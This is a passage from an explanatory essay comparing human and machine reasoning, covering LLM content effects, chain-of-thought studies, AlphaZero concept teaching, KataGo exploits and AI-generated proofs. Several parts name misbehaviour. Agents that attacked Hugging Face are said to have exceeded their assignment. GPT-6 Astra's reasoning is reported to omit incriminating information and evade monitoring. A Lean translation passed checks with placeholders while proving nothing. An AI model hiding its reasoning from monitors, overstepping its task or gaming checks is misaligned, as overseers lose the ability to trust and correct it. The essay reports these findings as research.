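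Nobody adds like this, but mathematicians have known the identities for centuries, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise what the network was doing. A system that has never read human text may therefore use steps that no person would take but that people can still understand. However, this network was tiny and had a single task with an unusually neat mathematical structure, so it is weak evidence about how a larger system would reason about medicine or politics.

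### When belief interferes with logic

Correct answers are a poor guide to how a system reasons. Shared mistakes are more informative, particularly if they are of a peculiar kind.

One such mistake is to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Suppose that all students read and that some readers write essays. Many people accept the conclusion that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, far fewer people accept the conclusion that some students are professors. Both arguments have the same form and both are invalid, because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

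Another example is the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people pick the D, but they choose the 3 much more often than the 7. Many more people answer correctly when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The logic is the same, and the correct cards are "beer" and "16".

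Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave problems like these to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have seen them in training. On easy questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were usually right whatever the content. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. Their main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. In the card task, realistic rules clearly helped people and three of the models, but the evidence for the other two was borderline.

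Even among arguments with the same type of content, the ones people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for the models. This makes it less likely that people and the models show similar content effects by coincidence.

People and language models can still make the same error for different reasons. A network that has learned to predict text may favour a believable conclusion because people write believable sentences more often, while a person may accept one for another reason. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies that found content effects in other kinds of inference, but describes the mechanisms behind them as poorly understood. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues traced the computation inside language models and found mechanisms for logical form that don't depend on the subject matter but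 are entangled with knowledge about the world. If so, the models don't just pick the likelier sentence but have learned something like a rule of logic, and their knowledge of the world interferes with it.

In stronger models, the effect has almost disappeared. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments and measured

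belief bias = accuracy when belief and logic agree − accuracy when they conflict

The average was 10.8 percentage points. It was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 for a weaker one.

The high figures are hard to interpret. Half of the arguments contain made-up words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues count the conclusions of these arguments as unbelievable. Based on their totals, a system that rejected every argument would be right on 64 of the 82 problems where belief and logic agree but on only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. It would have a bias of 52 points even though its answers did not depend on belief. The low figures are more reliable, because a system cannot score well on both groups by always giving the same answer.

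Poddar and colleagues also conclude that models handle logical form well but struggle to judge plausibility, the opposite of what people tend to do. This finding seems to result from how they scored the answers. They asked the models only whether each conclusion followed logically, then marked the same answers as if they were judgments of plausibility. A model that got every logical question right would have scored 82 out of 160, or 51%, on plausibility.

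The best models therefore seem to follow the norms of logic more closely than most people do, at least on short arguments, and to no longer make one of our habitual mistakes. They may still resemble people in other respects. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes the choices of people and models with the same measures, such as memory and strategy. When the models wrote out long reasoning before they answered, their strategies for drawing inferences moved closer to people's.

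These findings may be compatible, because people also reason differently when they take their time. In Lampinen and colleagues' card task, people overall did little better than chance, but those who spent longer were more accurate. A model that reasons at length might therefore resemble a careful person more than a typical one.

### People and models thinking aloud

Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition, a reasoning model's chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use it to store intermediate results, as a person does on paper during long division. The closest human equivalent is thinking aloud.

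Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine reasoning in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They used psychology research to list 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from a goal and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. They looked for these elements in 192,212 pieces of machine reasoning, which they attribute to 18 models. For a direct comparison, they collected 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 chains of thought from 15 of the models on the same problems. GPT-4.1 scored each element 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

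Every element that people used also appeared in the models' reasoning, and after an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models. One reason may be that people who think aloud leave out steps they have practised many times. The elements that people used more were awareness of their circumstances and of their own abilities and knowledge.

In one problem, the solver imagines a close friend who is warm in person but takes a day or two to answer messages. A person and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The person took 285 words and considered why the delays hurt, noting that prompt replies made them feel reassured. The model took 744 words and worked through the situation in order, as an outside observer.

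The larger difference is in what happens when reasoning goes wrong. The table gives average scores for four elements, adjusted for length.

| Element | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
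| Returning to an earlier step | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

People's reasoning tends to become incoherent when they get a problem wrong, and they sometimes remark that they are bad at this sort of problem. Models check themselves much less when they get one wrong, but they remain almost as coherent as when they are right. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may produce consistent text by default, whether or not the reasoning behind it is sound. A reader who looks for the usual human signs of confusion could easily miss a model's mistake.

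People and models also react differently to problems without a definite answer. People pay more attention to their goals and to what they don't know, and check their work about as often as on other problems. Models do less of all three. Li and colleagues connect this to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which a model can learn to check its work on problems whose answers can be verified. If they are right, models have learned self-checking as a technique for certain problems, whereas people also use it to deal with doubt.

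Models also tend to start building a solution before they have worked out what matters in the problem. Li and colleagues tried to correct this by adding instructions based on the order of steps in successful reasoning. The accuracy of the strongest group of models rose by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, while the weakest models did worse overall. The researchers conclude that capable models have reasoning abilities they don't use unless prompted. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions and supplied the reference answers for problems without a verifiable solution, so the models may have improved partly because their answers became more like Claude's.

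Li and colleagues found that largely the same elements are associated with success in people and in models, and suggest that any reasoner might need them to solve the problems. That would support the argument that all capable minds must share some basic rules. But the models learned from a vast amount of human writing, including worked solutions, so their similarity to people isn't independent evidence. The direct comparison also used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the leading systems of late 2026 might give different results.

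### Whether the text stays readable

Researchers can make such comparisons only if a model's chain of thought is readable. Pre-training teaches a model human language, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does not directly reward readable reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model whose reasoning it had trained through reinforcement learning alone, wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that were hard to understand.

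Strange wording doesn't prove that an AI system reasons differently from people, and the same is true of the codes that cooperating AI agents develop. A patient may be unable to read a doctor's notes even though the doctor worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms in the normal way.

Developers could reward a model for writing clear and sensible reasoning, but then it might learn to produce text that looks good regardless of the underlying computation. Pachocki says that OpenAI has therefore tried to reward only the outcome, not the chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. This was also the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users. Text that nobody corrects is more likely to be honest, but it is also freer to drift away from normal language.

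OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed within ordinary text, so the problem seems to be more that the chain of thought leaves things out than that the model has developed a private language.

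Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now do much of their reasoning while they communicate with people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise some of that communication, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and changing their own reasoning. Improvements in pre-training have also made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

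The last of these matters most for whether machines reason by human steps. A person who is good at arithmetic can do in their head what a beginner has to write down. A model that needs to write less may likewise be taking the same steps without writing them down, or it may be taking different ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it added 36 and 59. As models write out less of their reasoning, researchers have to rely more on methods for examining the network's internal workings, and so far they can explain only some of what they find there.

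A change in design could hide still more of the reasoning. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses "looped" Transformers. A Transformer is the type of network behind most language models. A looped one passes its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next word.

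The safety experts in Fortune's report feared that other companies would copy the technique used in Astra and take it further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

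### Human steps without human text

Every language model in these studies learned from human text, which could explain why the models showed the same content effects as people, used the same elements of reasoning and described addition the way schools teach it. A later system trained mostly on rewards or on material from other machines might therefore not reason in these ways.

The evidence doesn't settle whether a superintelligent AI would reason by human steps. It may keep some because they work, such as breaking a hard problem into easier ones, which Minsky expected any intelligence to do. Any system that makes mistakes also has a reason to check its results. A system might be more likely to drop habits that suit human limitations, such as adding long numbers one column at a time, which people do to avoid holding much in their heads.

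To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to study capable systems that never learned from people. Nanda and colleagues' network didn't learn from people, but it could only add. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go without human games are a better test, because people have spent centuries working out how to reason about the same positions.

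## Whether people can learn what superhuman systems know

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, found that many human chess concepts were detectable in its network's activity. Nothing in the training rewarded human-like play, so this is better evidence that human and machine reasoning converge than language models can provide. However, it comes from a single game, whose rules give all strong players much the same problems, such as keeping the king safe.

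Part of AlphaZero's advantage over people is calculation, but part may come from ideas that people don't have. If some ideas are beyond human understanding, they are likely to turn up in fields where machines are already ahead. But if Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers, they should be able to learn whatever the machines have found, given enough time and help.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

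Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They treat a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and assume it corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, which they describe by giving a weight to each number inside the network.

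AlphaZero picks its moves using a network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search, which follows these suggestions many moves ahead. To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale for rating chess players, so it had learned late in training any ideas about these positions that the weaker version lacked.

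In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and would be more active along the preferred line. They therefore looked for weights that satisfied this condition at every step:

weights · activity in the preferred line ≥ weights · activity in a rejected line

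The dot means multiplying each weight by its matching number and adding the results. Suppose the network had only three numbers, (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2, 4) in the rejected one. Weights of (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 5 and 1, so the first number might represent what makes the preferred line better. But weights of (0, 0, −1) would also work, with scores of −1 and −4. The layers the researchers searched have 16,384 numbers, so many more combinations of weights could work. They narrowed the choice by using many rejected lines and favouring solutions in which most weights are zero. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

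An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested familiar themes from a collection of strategy puzzles. The weights for these themes satisfied the condition in 92% of unseen cases. Strengthening a theme's pattern inside the network helped it solve more puzzles on that theme.

Many of the concepts this method produced were useless for teaching, for example because they applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained this version on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. It learned much faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

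The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games matched it more closely, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

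The filters limit what the study can show about cognitive closure. The novelty score measures what is missing from human games as AlphaZero represents them, so an idea that grandmasters know but that rarely comes up in play could score as novel. More importantly, the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker copy of AlphaZero had already learned, which probably excluded any that were very hard to teach.

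According to the 2023 version, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

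| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. If the lesson had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to go either way, eight or more would be improvements about 5.5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for changes as varied as theirs. The study had no comparison group that tried both sets of puzzles without a lesson in between, so it can't rule out that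 the later puzzles were easier by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. Black's pawn move weakens the area around the king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

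Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but not about combining them like this. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats an idea as relevant. People learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that steer them away from some good moves. AlphaZero gives less weight to piece values and more to space and activity. In one unsuccessful case, the grandmaster missed a move that prioritized gaining space over winning back material. Similarly, in the odd-one-out studies, networks and people shared many dimensions but weighted them differently.

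The chess study therefore mostly supports calling AlphaZero "alien" in the sense that it has ideas people were unlikely to think of. It is less clear whether AlphaZero also has alien concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture what it is tracking, and that it can be hard to see what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Cappelen and Dever's example of "gloobish" left open whether people could learn such a concept from a machine. If the grandmasters' improvement is real, people can at least begin to learn one from examples before anyone can define it, much as children learn what a dog is.

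### Go after move 37

People have had longer to learn from machines in Go. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that trained first on human games and then against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players usually avoided such moves because they give the opponent too much territory along the side. The part of AlphaGo that had learned from human games estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play the move, but the program's search found that it was strong.

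Move 37 is much like the ideas in Artiles and colleagues' "alien space of science", and AlphaGo calculated how unlikely a person was to play it. After AlphaGo played the move, players could work out that its purpose was to build influence towards the centre.

In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously untried moves more often, and these moves became associated with better play.

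Some of this improvement may be memorisation. A professional who copies a program's opening moves will score well when another program rates the moves, even without knowing why they are good. The new moves could also have come from programs, since professionals now train with them. Good play in positions a player had never studied with a program would be clearer evidence of understanding.

### A weakness that people could exploit

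People have also learned how to beat programs that normally play far better than they do. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could easily beat Wang's program.

The attacking program's main method was to let KataGo's stones form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and a member of the team, learned the method and used it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading programs.

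In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions that showed the trick, put it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and tried a different kind of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

These failures support the view that such systems are "alien" in the sense of having uneven abilities. A strong human player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo misses it while playing the rest of the game at a superhuman level. Anyone learning from KataGo would need to avoid learning this mistake. The same caution applies to the chess study, which counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer.

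### Checking a proof without understanding it

Machines have only recently begun to solve major mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve, and people could learn the ideas in one early result. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and pushing the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the maximum number of pairs could grow as *n* increases.

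In May 2026, an OpenAI model found arrangements of points that break the limit, using tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for very different purposes (Park, 2026, *Automation Without Understanding*). Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published an explanation on the day of the announcement. They had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before others could absorb it. The result was alien in the same way as move 37, because few people would have thought of using those tools but experts could follow it.

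Other results have been much harder to absorb, although software has confirmed that each step is valid. This is possible because checking a proof requires only that every step follow from earlier ones by an accepted rule. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. This is true when *n* is 1, because 1 = 1². If it is true for some *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives

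*n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)²

so it is true for the next number as well, and for every number after that. You can check each line of this proof and still not see what odd numbers have to do with squares. A picture makes it clearer. Start with one tile, add three along two sides to make a 2-by-2 square, and then add five to make a 3-by-3 square. Each odd number is the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

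Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. It can confirm the algebra in this example but doesn't supply the picture. People also have to check that the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove. Park describes how an automated attempt to translate the Erdős result into Lean filled a gap with placeholders. The code passed the software's checks but proved nothing.

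### What mathematicians make of the new proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced a 166-page paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI said that translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours (quoted in Willison, 2026).

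Mathematicians generally accepted the result because the Lean code ran as expected, but they learned little from the paper. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could still advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

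According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. People who study the paper may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

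OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in October, many with machine-checked proofs. Hindustan Times describes the many recent papers from AI companies as almost impenetrable to human readers. People may still be able to understand the ideas in them, because even an ordinary argument can be hard to follow if its author doesn't say what matters.

People may also be unable to fully understand a proof that rests on familiar ideas. Another Millennium problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October, OpenAI claimed to have solved the first part of the problem by proving that the theory has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result in November, after checking that the Lean code stated the right problem.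 They had also seen the 1,147-page written proof, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" it. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. If so, the AI's advantage was that it could do more work, not that it had concepts people lack.

The largest gap so far between checking a proof and understanding it involves the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in November that he had found a proof with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and that the work produced more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge has not released. Reading them at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

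The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, published slightly later, says that no outsider had yet reported confirming the statement, which appears to conflict with the certificate. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Nobody can fully check that claim until the two release a missing file of numerical data.

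Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude supplied key steps, and he said his own summary of its parts "might make zero sense". He expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it, and added, "Now the work on RH can begin." It is too early to say whether mathematicians will find a simpler route. If they do, the proof will have been opaque only at first, as the Erdős result was, though on a much larger scale.

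### Larger gaps

None of these cases is evidence of alien goals, since the systems did what people built them to do, which was to win games or prove theorems. Nobody has shown that any idea these systems produced is impossible for people to learn. This fits Deutsch's view, but we would also expect it if cognitive closure begins with ideas somewhat harder than these.

The chess players who learned from AlphaZero were already among the best in the world. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that, with help, learners can manage some things just beyond what they can do alone. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same puzzles. A superintelligence might be further ahead of grandmasters than they are of beginners.

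Some beginners become grandmasters by learning many intermediate ideas over several years. A large gap in understanding may likewise consist of many small ones. On Deutsch's view, people could always cross such a gap step by step, while a defender of cognitive closure would say that some step is beyond any human. The cases so far can't settle this because people have attempted only the first few steps.

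Researchers could test it further by repeating the chess experiment with ideas from increasingly strong programs. If the grandmasters learned less each time but caught up with more lessons, the difficulty would be time and teaching. If extra lessons stopped helping while weaker programs could still learn the ideas, that would be some evidence of closure, though not proof, since someone might later find a better way to teach them.

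People could also fall behind even if they were able to understand every idea. If a team of experts took a month to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, it would need about 60 years to get through them all, and the models would keep producing more. Mathematicians could still rely on results they hadn't understood if Lean had checked them.

Most fields have nothing like Lean. In medicine, people can test an answer they don't understand by trying it on patients, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But a clinical trial can take years, and it shows how well a treatment worked for the people in the trial, not that it will work in every case.

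## AI as an extension of human thinking

Those who see AI as an extension of human thinking regard it as the newest and fastest in a long series of aids that includes language, writing and mathematics. Most people, for example, can multiply two five-digit numbers on paper, but very few can do it in their heads, and nobody thinks this makes paper more intelligent than people. In the popular version of this view, set out in The Next Web's *AI is the next phase of human evolution* (2017), people will integrate AI into their own thinking, and humans, not computers, will become superintelligent.

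History gives this view a good deal of support. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and human brains have probably changed little since people invented it, yet we can now predict eclipses and sequence genes. Almost all of that gain must have come from tools people made and knowledge they taught one another. If we count that gain as growth in human ability, it seems arbitrary to exclude gains made with a language model.

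The view that AI extends human thinking depends on whether people joined to AI would keep contributing as it improves. A person doing arithmetic with pencil and paper still does the thinking. Unlike paper, AI gets better at arithmetic, and a person with a much better AI system might have nothing left to add.

### From pencils to computers

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that every educated person is already augmented. He credited problem-solving to the whole system of a person and the language, artefacts and methods in which that person has trained. Improving one part can change how all the others work. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied passages from old drafts, much as we now copy and paste. Its owner could write thoughts down in any order and sort them later, and so handle more complicated arguments.

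Engelbart divided the growth of human thinking into four stages. People first learned to form concepts, and then to represent them with symbols, so that a shepherd with 27 sheep could remember one number instead of what each sheep looks like. In the third stage, people began to move symbols around outside their heads, with a stick in the sand or a pencil on paper. Engelbart expected computers that rearrange symbols automatically to bring about the fourth. He also suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols shape their language and the thoughts they can have.

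Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it to see the effect of a worse tool. He wrote more slowly, and his writing was larger and less precise. He thought a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and made fewer long arguments. The experiment tested only handwriting, so his claim about civilisation is conjecture, though it is hard to imagine how anyone could have developed modern mathematics without writing it down.

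In Engelbart's system the human keeps the central role. The machine helps the person develop an understanding, and the key decision comes from that understanding. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, gave people a similar role but was less sure that they would keep it. He wrote that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years". They would also form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He compared the partnership he hoped for to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

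Licklider conceded that machines would probably eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking. He expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary and guessed that it might last 15 years, though he said it could be 10 or 500. He also noticed that automation can reverse the roles. In some large computer systems of his day, the operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He suggested that one might call these systems "humanly extended machines".

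### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind, not just an aid to it. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. If a brain implant did the turning, we would presumably call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

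Clark and Chalmers make a similar case about beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say Otto believed it too, even before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

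They don't think this is true of everything a person could look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because:

- he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it
- he can get at the information easily
- he accepts what it says automatically
- he consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there

Clark and Chalmers are less certain about the last condition, since people may acquire beliefs without noticing. They thought the internet would fail several conditions for most people.

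A chatbot on a phone can easily meet the first two, but it has trouble with the others. Much of what it writes is new to the user, who can't have accepted it in the past. And because language models make mistakes, a sensible user doesn't accept their answers automatically. The less people check an AI system, the more it resembles Otto's notebook, but the less control they have over what becomes part of their mind.

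These conditions apply to beliefs, however. The philosopher Gertler separates the argument into a claim about processing and a more contentious claim about particular beliefs. A calculator that someone always carries might be part of how they think even if they didn't believe its answers before seeing them, and so might an AI system.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a thing can be connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. A mathematician needs a pencil to do a long calculation, but the pencil doesn't do mathematics. The objection works less well against AI, because a language model does carry out steps that we'd call thinking if a person took them. But this makes it harder to say whose thinking it is. Clark and Chalmers accept that in a very close couple, one partner's memory may serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. The partner is still a separate person, who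 may have other plans. An AI system could likewise be part of its user's mind by Clark and Chalmers's test and still pursue aims of its own.

Clark applied the idea to current systems in a 2025 article, "Extending Minds with Generative AI". He argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature, and that fears about AI repeat Plato's worry that writing would ruin people's memories. As one example, he notes that professional Go players' moves became more original after superhuman programs appeared. He also wants people to learn when to trust these systems. Otto could check his notebook by walking to 53rd Street, but it is much harder to learn when to trust a system whose answers one can't check.

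*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) argues that generative AI needs its own category, between intended creation, which a person directs from within, and the extended processes that Clark and Chalmers describe. For example, a writer may accept a program's ending to a sentence because it seems to be what they were going to say. They may have had that thought already, or the suggestion may have put it there, and they may not be able to tell which. This problem doesn't arise for Otto, the man in Clark and Chalmers's example who uses a notebook as his memory, because the notebook contains only what he wrote in it.

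Some philosophers ask instead whether the person has changed. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes a common distinction between enhancements, which alter how someone functions, and mere tools. A calculator gives you the right answer but doesn't make you better at mathematics, because it does the calculation for you. By this standard, most uses of AI today are not enhancements, however much they improve the result. The paper uses the term "intellectual augmentation" for both enhancements and tools.

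### A technology made from other people's thinking

A language model can also extend human thinking by giving its user access to other people's knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and two colleagues, compares large models in this respect to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, compresses a vast amount of information about who has what and who wants it, and buyers can act on the price without knowing the details. A language model similarly produces usable summaries of an enormous body of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

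This helps to explain why language models share so many human categories, as the odd-one-out experiments found. It also makes sense of their usefulness without supposing another mind is at work. Farrell and colleagues argue that people invent new beliefs and goals, while technologies like these only transmit and reorganise them. They accept that someone may eventually build an artificial agent, but deny that large models are agents or will become agents by getting bigger. Farrell and Shalizi repeat in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

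Events since 2025 make this view harder to maintain. Companies now train models to succeed at long tasks as well as to reproduce patterns in text, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their assignment. One can still call such a system a cultural technology because of what it learned from, but it also does things no library does. The description fits AlphaZero even less, since it learned chess without human games to summarise.

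Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* goes further, describing these models as extending structures of understanding already present in human language and arguing that they cannot generate genuinely new relations between concepts because they have no experience of the world to correct them. The Erdős result is a problem for this claim, because the model that found it connected two distant parts of mathematics. Both ideas already existed, but refusing to count the connection as new for that reason would also rule out much of the best human mathematics.

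Even if Farrell and colleagues are right, people may not remain in charge, because a technology that consists entirely of human knowledge and choices can still produce results that nobody chose. Nobody directs a market as a whole, and Farrell and colleagues blame the 2008 financial crisis partly on central banks that watched a few simplified measures while trouble built up in housing.

### The part that runs at human speed

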